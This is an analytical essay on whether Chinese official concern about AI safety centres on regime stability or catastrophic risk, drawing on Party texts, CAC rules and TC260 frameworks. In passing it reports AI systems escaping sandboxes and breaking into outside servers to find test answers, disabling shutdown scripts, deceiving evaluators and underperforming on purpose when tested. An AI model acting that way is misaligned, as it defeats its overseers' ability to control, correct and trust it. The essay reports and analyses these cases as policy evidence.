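# Is Chinese official concern about AI safety about regime stability or catastrophic risk to humanity?

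## The two readings and how to test them

Since 2023, China's leaders, regulators and Communist Party journals have spoken more and more about AI safety. Observers abroad disagree about what worries them. Some think the concern is regime stability, which includes censorship, social order and the Party's hold on power. Others think Chinese officials have begun to fear catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, from people misusing AI or from an AI acting against human wishes. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

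The disagreement matters outside China too. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from Americans. They say the United States should slow AI development before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't, so the United States can't slow down. Many of the people who told Thompson this also said they weren't experts on China. The premise that China won't slow down looks safe if Chinese officials fear only for their own rule. It is much weaker if they also fear runaway AI, although a government can fear a technology and still race to build it.

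### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, explains that AI safety is about human control over AI, while AI security covers hacking and "content security". In China, content security largely means keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output. An official who promises AI *anquan* may therefore be thinking of a model that resists its operators, a breached server or a chatbot that insults Xi Jinping. Ding says it is sometimes unclear which sense is meant in a policy document.

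Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes "safety/security" where he cannot tell which one officials mean. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) says that senior leaders for years promised AI that would be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and that the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology, and hardly at all to the technical safety of the systems.

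Sometimes the surrounding text settles the meaning. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of top Party leaders held about once every five years, adopted a decision with a short call for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan noted that the clause appears in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while a different section covers the content that generative AI produces. He concluded that the drafters meant large-scale threats to the public, not what chatbots say about politics. His inference is good, but it doesn't establish whether they had in mind rogue AI or something closer to an industrial accident. The Party's follow-up texts didn't clarify this much. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, whereas an op-ed in the *People's Daily* discussed the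 risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology".

### Political security as the "fundamental task"

The doctrine behind the word is what Xi called a holistic view of national security in a 2014 speech, reproduced in English in China Daily's *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021). The doctrine makes the people's security the ultimate goal, political security the fundamental task and economic security the foundation. Political security here means the security of Communist Party rule, the political system and the official ideology.

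The doctrine is also very broad. The glossary entry in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm* describes a "maximalist" idea of security, which requires officials to emphasize threats that armies cannot stop as much as military ones. Xi's list includes culture, ecology, information, science and technology, and nuclear security. The doctrine could easily cover an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody can switch off.

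The doctrine has room for catastrophic risk, but it also gives every official who writes about AI *anquan* a standing reason to put threats to Party rule near the top, whatever that official privately fears most. The people who run the system have often used the doctrine for narrowly political purposes. When Minister of State Security Chen Yixin reviewed its first ten years in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, the achievements he chose included Hong Kong's 2020 National Security Law and more formal national security education.

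### Who speaks for the state

A good part of the dispute comes from people quoting texts of very different weight. A rough ranking, from the top:

1. Decisions of the Party's Central Committee, such as the Third Plenum decision, which set the direction for the whole state.
2. Xi's own speeches, and his remarks to the Politburo, the small body of top Party leaders. The newsletter ChinaTalk counts his remarks at an April 2025 Politburo "study session" on AI among very few direct statements from him on the subject. Even these reach the public at second hand: DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of the session, notes that the fullest account is a report by Xinhua, the state news agency.
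3. Plans and regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet.
4. Rules and statements from a single ministry or regulator. For AI the main one is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. The Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence service, belongs at this level, and so does the Foreign Ministry, whose statements are largely for audiences abroad.
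5. Standards and guidance from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the CAC's guidance on AI. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, with editions in September 2024, 2025 and 2026, binds nobody.
6. Commentaries and signed essays in Party media.

The last group needs some care because the name on an essay may not belong to a person. The China Media Project (2022), a research group that studies Chinese media, explained that the byline "Zhong Zuwen" sounds like a shortened form of "article of the Organization Department", the Party office in charge of staffing. Gitter and Fang (2018), in *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, studied a number of such names and concluded that the commentaries give the view of the Party organ behind them. They rank these commentaries below the premium commentaries of the *People's Daily*, the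 newspaper that CSIS, another Washington think tank, calls the Party's official mouthpiece.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance by "Qing Yuan" (青原, 2026). It warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The byline shares two characters with "Zheng Qingyuan", the name on a series of major *People's Daily* editorials that the China Media Project (2010) linked to Party writing teams. A team probably wrote the *Qiushi* essay too, but we can't tell from the name alone which office was behind it. As the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view and not a change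 of policy.

A Central Committee decision has high political rank, but companies have no legal duty to change anything until a regulator writes a rule. Political rank still affects how much weight a statement deserves. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to stay under human control, and Sheehan gave the statement little weight because it was soft law from one ministry. Two years later Xi put nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, and Sheehan took them as a principle that the top leadership had endorsed.

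### Who holds which view

Thorbecke (2026) states the regime-stability reading most plainly in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, a September Bloomberg column, arguing that Beijing is less afraid of rogue AI than of people using AI to tear society apart. Sacha Halter goes further in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, arguing that the Party worries above all about its control over the political process. The China Media Project also supports this reading, basing its argument on the wording of China's technical standards.

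Thorbecke and Halter both rely on an essay that Chen Yixin published that month. Chen heads the security service and wrote mostly about threats to security and stability, so his essay is weaker evidence about the leadership as a whole than Thorbecke or Halter suggests. Thorbecke's view has since shifted a little. Three weeks later, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote that threats to jobs and critical infrastructure were making it harder for China to dismiss the alarm as an American obsession.

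Regime stability covers more than censorship, which makes the regime-stability reading stronger. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes a Party that worries both about AI displacing workers and about how worried the workers are. A government can have these concerns without worrying about human extinction or what chatbots write about politics.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and reports on it to readers abroad, takes the other side. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that Chinese and foreign scientists already agreed to some extent on the importance of risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas. Concordia had also found city governments calling for research into aligning AGI with human intentions. But agreement among scientists does not show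 that leaders agree, and Concordia itself reported that the state had yet to make a major investment in safety research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, makes the claim about the state directly. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) is a three-page collection of quotations that opens with the thesis that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. At a Shanghai conference that month, Xi spoke of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotations are real, and some come from China's most senior leaders. But MIRI chose them because they were promising and mixed scientists' statements with officials',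 and nearly all the officials were addressing foreigners at the UN, at Davos or at international conferences. The memo can therefore show that Chinese leaders are willing to say such things to foreign audiences, but not what they put first at home.

Sheehan stands between the camps. In 2024 he argued that concern about extreme risks had started among China's elite scientists and was gaining some traction with top policymakers, while fear of falling behind the United States remained at least as strong. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, a September interview with Alex Colville (2024) of the China Media Project, he said that the Party used to talk about AI "safety" mostly in terms of ideology, political stability and content, but that in the previous year officials had begun to use the term in something closer to the Western sense. He also said that the Politburo had ended the CAC's sole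 control of AI governance because it now saw the issue as a matter of national power, which is a reason for high-level attention unrelated to catastrophe.

Two more explanations compete with all of these, and it is easy to mix them up with one or the other.

One is diplomacy. In November 2023, at a British summit, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI (general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability of their time). Sheehan observed that China had good reason to sign whether or not its leaders shared the fears in the text, since signing kept China in the international discussions. Talk of shared danger is also useful for arguing against Washington. In September 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), by Chen Qingrui of the state-run *Global Times*, argued that because AI risks are shared,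 America should stop trying to win. That same month the Foreign Ministry dismissed an American call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Yet *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that Xi then went to Washington, said that AI must stay under human control and secured an agreement on a bilateral AI dialogue, though neither side agreed to slow anything down.

The other is growth. Chinese policy advisers like to quote an old Party line: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that control and growth have competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017, and that the balance shifts with how strong China believes itself to be. On this view, officials may sincerely fear for the regime, for humanity, or for both, and still back down when a safeguard threatens the industry. They have backed down on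 censorship too. Sheehan told Colville that the CAC watered down its 2023 rules on generative AI after other parts of the bureaucracy objected on economic grounds.

### Why both can be true

The Party insists on authority over newspapers, churches and private companies, and has no reason to exempt AI. Even without a theory of superintelligence, it would object to an AI that nobody controls. The tools for protecting regime stability and for reducing catastrophic risk also overlap. Ding suggested to Sixth Tone that the algorithm registry China introduced in 2022, under rules aimed at online content, could one day help regulate AGI.

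Some AI systems would raise one concern but not the other. A chatbot that recounts forbidden history but could not help anyone build a weapon threatens only political security. A model that always follows the Party line, but helps a stranger design a pathogen and hides its reasoning from its developers, poses a catastrophic risk without challenging the Party politically. How regulators treat the second kind of model is far better evidence of which concern motivates them than another speech about keeping AI "controllable".

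### What each reading predicts

Official lists of risks are the easiest evidence to find and probably the weakest. If the real concern is regime stability, the lists should open with political content, rumour and social order, and any mention of extinction should be late and vague. If the concern is catastrophic risk, they should name specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or models that copy themselves, and describe them in more detail with each edition. Order alone proves little. The *Qiushi* essay lists deepfakes and the manipulation of opinion first and human survival last, but it introduces the last risk as the more alarming one. Audience is a better clue. If officials raise extreme risks mainly for diplomatic reasons, those risks should appear more in speeches to foreigners than in documents that only Chinese officials and companies will read.

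Binding duties are harder to fake than statements of concern. If officials mainly want to protect regime stability, we should expect enforceable rules on what a model may say to the public, and only voluntary guidance on extreme risks. Rules to prevent catastrophe would also have to cover work inside laboratories, because a model can be dangerous before the public uses it.

Tests before release can also help distinguish the two readings, because regulators choose what to test for. A regulator worried about political security will ask a model about Party history and count the bad answers. One worried about catastrophe will check whether the model can hack a power grid, assist with a pathogen or evade its overseers, and will have the power to stop its release if it can do any of these.

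The best test is probably what officials will sacrifice for safety, since all four explanations are compatible with gestures that require little sacrifice. Accepting delays and less capable models to control political content would favour the regime-stability reading, while accepting delays, withholding models or funding substantial research to reduce extreme risks would favour the catastrophic-risk reading. If growth comes first, officials should weaken both kinds of safeguard whenever they start to impede it, so the test is which kind they weaken less. If safety talk is diplomacy, officials should favour measures that burden other countries, especially the United States.

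Even if these tests count against the catastrophic-risk reading, officials might still take the danger seriously but see no hurry, because they doubt that Chinese models are capable enough to pose it yet. Thorbecke reported in October 2026 that Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, had wondered aloud whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American developers debate. If officials share his doubt, the duties and the testing should become stricter as Chinese models catch up.

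## What Party leaders and state bodies have said

In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, asked the Security Council to keep AI from "turning into a runaway wild horse". He also wanted governments to make sure that "risks beyond human control do not occur", according to MIRI's collection of quotations. Three months later Xi launched the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which was vaguer about such risks. The preamble to the English version (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023) ties "unpredictable risks" to the future of humanity without naming any. The Chinese text opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate opinion, spread false information or interfere in another state's internal affairs, social system and social order. China's foreign policy on AI therefore already covered regime stability in 2023, and the Initiative spelled it out more fully than loss of control.

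### From the Third Plenum to Shanghai

In July 2024, the Third Plenum directed China's officials to build a system for AI safety oversight. The instruction appeared in the national security chapter of the plenum's decision, but neither the decision nor the official explainer specified which dangers the system should guard against first.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition among countries". He compared the result to a "gray rhino", a large, obvious threat that people ignore, and proposed making rules under the United Nations. Ding may have had catastrophes in mind, since a race gives developers a reason to skimp on safety. But he spoke the day after Donald Trump returned to the White House, and many in the hall would have heard his warning as criticism of Washington.

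Xinhua's report on Xi's speech to the Politburo on 25 April 2025, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), is mostly about development. Xi wanted China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on itself and concentrate on applications, while steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". He also said that AI brings unprecedented risks. Zhang quoted that line in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an op-ed for the news site Huanqiu, and listed biased algorithms, misuse of data, privacy, deepfakes, jobs and ethics, followed by loss of control over the technology. Zhang expected these risks to cause disorder in the economy and society, and possibly to threaten national security and the international order. The op-ed shows how easily a Chinese commentator could fit loss of control into a familiar argument about stability, though it isn't policy.

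Xi was much clearer on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Early in his keynote speech (2026) he asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" The second of his four proposals, after open innovation, was to take risk more seriously. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, treats the speech as the moment when this concern reached China's highest-level political messaging. That seems right, because "human control" is hard to read as a phrase about censorship, whereas "safe" AI can mean politically safe AI. In the same speech, however, Xi criticised countries that stretch national security to cover AI, a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls.

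### Three texts from autumn 2026

Three more detailed texts followed in the autumn, all in Chinese.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, named five risks at a press conference for China's national cybersecurity week. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported them in this order:

1. AI is inherently fragile. Developers cannot fully explain its reasoning, and a tiny change to an input can produce a wrong answer.
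2. A jump in capability has brought "extreme loss of control" into view. Wang pointed to frontier models that, during safety evaluations, got out of their sandboxes (closed environments that keep a model away from real systems) and attacked outside systems in actual use.
3. AI agents now carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Wang singled out OpenClaw, an agent that became hugely popular early in 2026 and can run commands on its user's computer.
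4. People misuse AI, with effects on online information, biological research and jobs.
5. Some countries practise "technological hegemony", through export controls, false test reports about other countries' models and foreign values that enter through training data.

Harmful content, the CAC's usual business, is only one part of the fourth risk. That order is surprising for an agency that outsiders know mainly as a censor, though it probably partly reflects the occasion, since Wang works on cybersecurity and was speaking at a cybersecurity event. A colleague from the CAC's content departments might have started with a different risk. Wang was also brief about biology, and the stated worry was that AI could lead people to cross ethical lines in research, a lesser danger than an engineered pandemic. But Wang was concrete about loss of control, citing things that models had already done, none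 of which involved political speech.

Chen Yixin's essay appeared twelve days later in *Zhongguo Wangxin*, the CAC's magazine. In the opening, which the news outlet Caixin reprinted, the state security minister called AI the main arena of global technological competition. A little further on, in the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he made innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". So even the head of the security service began with the race. The financial news service Gelonghui set out his six risks at length:

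1. Political security: "hostile forces" use deepfakes, generated articles and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours, which threatens the political system and the official ideology.
2. Cyberattack: American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much cheaper to find and exploit flaws in China's critical infrastructure.
3. Espionage and leaks: foreign agencies gather data with AI, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive material to foreign products.
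4. Monopoly: countries with a lead in AI use export controls and closed technology to hold others back.
5. Social governance: opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions cause trouble that existing law is too slow to handle.
6. War: algorithms that see, judge and strike more precisely decide who has the initiative. Chen's example was the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

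Loss of control is not one of the six. In five of them, the danger comes from other people or other states. The other one, fifth on the list, comes closest to a fault in the technology itself, but there Chen was concerned about bias, trust and who is responsible when a system makes the decision.

Chen and Wang were both alarmed by models that quickly find software flaws. Chen then discussed the states and organisations that might use these models against China, while Wang discussed models that break out of tests. Both also singled out OpenClaw. Chen listed it under leaks, and Wang described it as an agent with too much power over its user's machine, which an attacker could take over. The differences between their lists may reflect their offices more than any ranking of risks by the Party leadership.

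Chen's ministry also pays attention to AI that misbehaves. On 17 September, four days after his essay, it released details of a case in which, according to the China News Service headline *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节*, AI "hijacked" websites and secretly built an "underground forum". The ministry's decision to publicise this case is evidence against the view, based on Chen's six risks, that Chinese security officials worry only about human enemies.

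Of the three texts, only the *Qiushi* essay that Qing Yuan (青原) signed in November raises a threat to human survival. The warning comes near the end of a paragraph about cross-border risks, after faked recordings of politicians, doctored historical footage, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could speed up a conflict. The writers say that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing growth in AI's abilities, it might acquire goals people did not intend. They draw a diplomatic conclusion from all these risks, that no country can deal with them alone.

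The other autumn texts support Sheehan's judgement that nothing so authoritative had gone this far. Wang asked for vigilance about loss of control but did not mention survival, and Chen's six risks do not include machines with their own goals.

The advice that follows the warning is much milder. Qing Yuan wants safety testing and emergency response at every stage of AI's life cycle, "red lines", and room for industry to experiment. The essay doesn't specify where the red lines should be. For international cooperation, it recommends starting with "low-sensitivity" work such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Joint risk assessment would bear directly on runaway AI, but it is among the fields where Qing Yuan says distrust between major powers has made progress difficult.

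People who thought an intelligence explosion was close would probably not want to spend the first few years on flood alerts, though there is a reasonable defence of this order. Governments that distrust each other may need easy projects first, and the writers admit that full agreement is out of reach for now.

Wang, Chen and Qing Yuan also accuse certain countries of using export controls to split the global AI industry. Wang lists this as the fifth risk and Chen as the fourth. The United States is plainly the main target.

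### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

Officials also talk about runaway AI to domestic audiences, which they would have little reason to do if they mainly wanted to please foreign ones. Two days after Xi's Shanghai speech, a Chinese-language Xinhua commentary quoted his words on preventing loss of control and keeping AI under human control. The next day *Banyuetan*, a magazine that Xinhua runs for the Party's Propaganda Department, reprinted the commentary. On 1 December the *People's Daily* was still quoting his call to keep AI "safe and controllable".

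Editors of Party media answer to the Party, so publication shows that the Party permits an idea, and this much repetition shows that propaganda officials are promoting it. Repetition doesn't show their reasons or how high a priority the idea is, since people can repeat a slogan without giving anything up.

The domestic articles are also vague about what could go wrong. They say that AI must stay under control but explain little about what would happen if it didn't. The Xinhua commentary listed biased algorithms, information bubbles and the abuse of data as the dangers of neglecting risk, and said that keeping AI controllable did not mean putting it in shackles. In June the *People's Daily* had called AI a "key variable" for national security.

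Chinese texts for domestic and foreign readers differ more over politics. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented Chen's essay to English readers under a headline about controlling risk and a subheading about outdated laws. Neither mentions political security, which Chen had put first for his Chinese readers. This is only one article, but it suggests that readers who rely on China's English-language media could underestimate the concern for regime stability.

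Officials and state media may also raise the danger to make the United States look bad, and there is better evidence for this. In July 2026 OpenAI gave a hacking test to two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. Its researchers had relaxed some safety restrictions but had not given the models direct access to the internet. The models found a security flaw and reached the internet anyway. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. In a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, which carries less weight than the printed journal, Zhong Yan (2026) compared the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall to search the teacher's office for the answers.

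Zhong argues that American policy follows the market and neglects safety, while the European Union regulates so strictly that it hampers innovation. This comparison flatters China by placing it between two extremes. But Zhong spends far more space on how an AI might get out of control, which suggests that the aim was not only to embarrass Washington. The commentary explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that covers the Earth in paperclips because making them is its only goal. It also reports the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, and the reply from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines.

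Zhong also argues, on the website of the Party's main theory journal, that content control is not enough to make AI safe. Even if people could guarantee that every sentence an AI produces is safe, they could not be sure that its eventual actions would be, because it may combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never thought of.

The Straits Times reported that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. This made it harder to treat such escapes as an American failing. When Wang described escapes to the press on 1 September, Wang attributed them to "several technology giants" and blamed no country.

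On 10 September, the state-run site Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report about three researchers at the American company Anthropic, who feared that AI out of control could destroy humanity within the decade. The excerpt in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) relays their fears without ridicule. Yet in the same month the *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. These positions are compatible, because a Chinese editor can believe that AI is dangerous and also suspect that an American company wants a slowdown while America is ahead. But the attack suggests that state media will accept American warnings about AI more readily than American proposals for dealing with the danger.

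### What China has signed

China has made few international commitments on AI, and most are general. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, it agreed with other governments that AI should be safe and "human-centric" and that countries should cooperate on cross-border risks, but neither point requires a government to change what its companies do.

Xi and President Biden reached a more specific understanding in November 2024, agreeing that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI notes. This addresses a catastrophic risk, but both men probably gave up little, since few leaders would want to let a machine have that control anyway.

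China has also created its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai in 2026. Qing Yuan presents it as a response to developing countries' wishes and a way to promote both the development and governance of AI, so extreme risks are at most part of its work.

At the United Nations in September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Xi's visit to Washington that month added only the promise of a dialogue. None of these commitments limits what a Chinese company may train or release. Such limits would have to come from China's own rules. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, had told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

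## What the rules require and what companies do

A Chinese company that wants to release a chatbot to the public must first satisfy the CAC that the chatbot gives acceptable answers. No binding rule requires the company to check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or would deceive the people testing it. Officials have described both dangers, but mostly in guidance that companies may legally ignore.

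### Permission to launch

The main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), it requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, deal fairly, respect individual rights and be adequately transparent and reliable. If a service can sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also register the model and pass a security assessment before release.

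Influence over the public therefore triggers the assessment, regardless of how capable the model is. A company could train a much more dangerous model and never need an assessment if it used the model only in-house.

TC260 specified what the assessment involves, first in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024, and then in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is formally only recommended, but companies have to follow it in practice because they must file their models with the CAC before they can legally launch them, and the CAC applies the standard.

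### Sorting the 31 risks

Both texts list 31 risks in five groups. In the 2024 document they break down like this:

| Group | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security or image; separatism; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and obscenity; false and harmful information; anything else the law bans |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation, health, other |
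| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets, unfair competition and similar |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Unreliable service | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers where the stakes are high, as in medicine |

Three of the 31 items on the standard's list are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. Governments everywhere worry about terrorism, ethnic hatred and false information, but Chinese officials can stretch all three to cover dissent. Between three and eight items are therefore political, depending on how one reads the list's first group. That is fewer than the standard's reputation suggests. More than half of the items concern discrimination and personal rights.

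The tests give politics more weight. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. Under the 2024 document, each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A separate bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, all from the first two groups, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. There must also be at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a company can't pass by blocking every sensitive topic.

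None of the 31 risks is catastrophic. But the 2024 document also told providers to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for models that help people write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. So the drafters knew about these dangers early in 2024 but chose not to set test questions or a pass rate for them. The national standard doesn't seem to have kept the clause, since Zhang and colleagues cite it only from the 2024 text and urge TC260 to build a new standard on it.

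### The argument from the standards

In a 2025 article for the China Media Project, Colville used these standards to challenge Western researchers who thought Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety were converging. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had found a "surprising consensus" on safeguards in a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville replied that ten of the 17 had also helped draft the national standard. When they promised to "red-team" their models (probe them with hostile questions), they knew the CAC would expect many of those questions to be political.

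Colville also looked at sample questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies helped write. In these questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity". Colville then asked three approved Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's named a few, along with some official ones. Colville concluded that China's first priority is control for political ends.

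The test covered only three chatbots and a few questions, but it isn't needed to show that the CAC can refuse permission to launch and has chosen to use that power to control what models output. This is the strongest evidence that official concern is about regime stability. However, the CAC's enforcement may lag behind what worries officials. Colville was also writing before TC260 published the second and third editions of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

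### Three editions of a voluntary framework

The framework's account of loss of control has become more concrete. In Framework 1.0, released in September 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. In Framework 2.0, released a year later, this scenario begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times. TC260 also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily (2025), that the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

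*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes other additions in Framework 2.0. TC260 warned that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It also discussed the risks of open models, including the risk that criminals could train malicious versions.

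Sheehan and Singer also judged that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience, which counts against diplomacy as the main explanation. Both editions did come with an official English translation, and TC260 presented the first as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But TC260 released Framework 2.0 during China's own cybersecurity week rather than the following week, when the UN General Assembly was meeting, and Chinese standards bodies were already using the first edition to plan their work.

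TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September, the day after Chen Yixin's essay. Its preface warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself, with each gain speeding up the next, and that humans might be unable to predict or control its pace and direction. The framework calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks, and for prompt action against risks to human survival.

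The biggest change in Framework 3.0 is how it classifies loss of control. In the first two editions, the passage on this risk described a future AI. Framework 3.0 still places AI escaping human control altogether under "derivative" risks, which cover AI's wider effects on society, culture, ethics and the environment. But some of the behaviour that could lead to it now appears much earlier, among the inherent faults of models, between jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and algorithms that nobody can explain. The behaviour listed there includes taking system privileges without permission, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working and models that did worse on purpose when they noticed a test. Another case, in which models broke into outside systems to raise their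 test scores, closely matches the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The drafters still include political content. Under both jailbreaks and bad training data, they list the risk that a model will produce "illegal information", a category that in China includes banned political speech. They also repeat the complaint about foreign export controls, this time as a risk to the supply chain. They call innovation the "first priority" in the same sentence that makes preventing risk their starting point and goal. That wording dates from the 2024 edition, so it isn't a new retreat from safety.

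In an appendix, TC260 says regulators should grade risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and should match safeguards to the grade. Framework 2.0 had five grades, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. This approach is much closer than the Interim Measures to what a regulator worried about catastrophe would want, because it takes a model's ability into account.

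Framework 3.0, including its grades, is voluntary, like the earlier editions. But in a state television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. It is unclear how much regulators could measure today. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official from the CAC's data and technology centre admitted that China still lacks regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails.

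### How much is becoming binding

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into enforceable standards faster than the United States would. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards are now in force. But the ones they mention concern labels on AI-generated content, a familiar subject for a regulator of online information. They write that content control has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change.

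The highest-ranking new provision is Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. It provides for AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. A commentary on Guangming Online praised it for writing the national AI strategy into law for the first time. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, pointed out that Article 20 creates no new legal requirements.

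Emergency planning has gone a little further. In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities have real catastrophes in mind, and they may be right. But the guidelines TC260 issued that September, which sort AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China.

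AI agents have led regulators to address the problem of control more directly. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave the final decision to the user. Guidelines usually carry less legal force than regulations, but TC260 has also made agent safety one of its six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026. When the agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments early in the year, the authorities quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security.

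Courts may add some pressure on companies. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company that ignored its system's known tendency to evade control could therefore lose in court, but only after someone was harmed.

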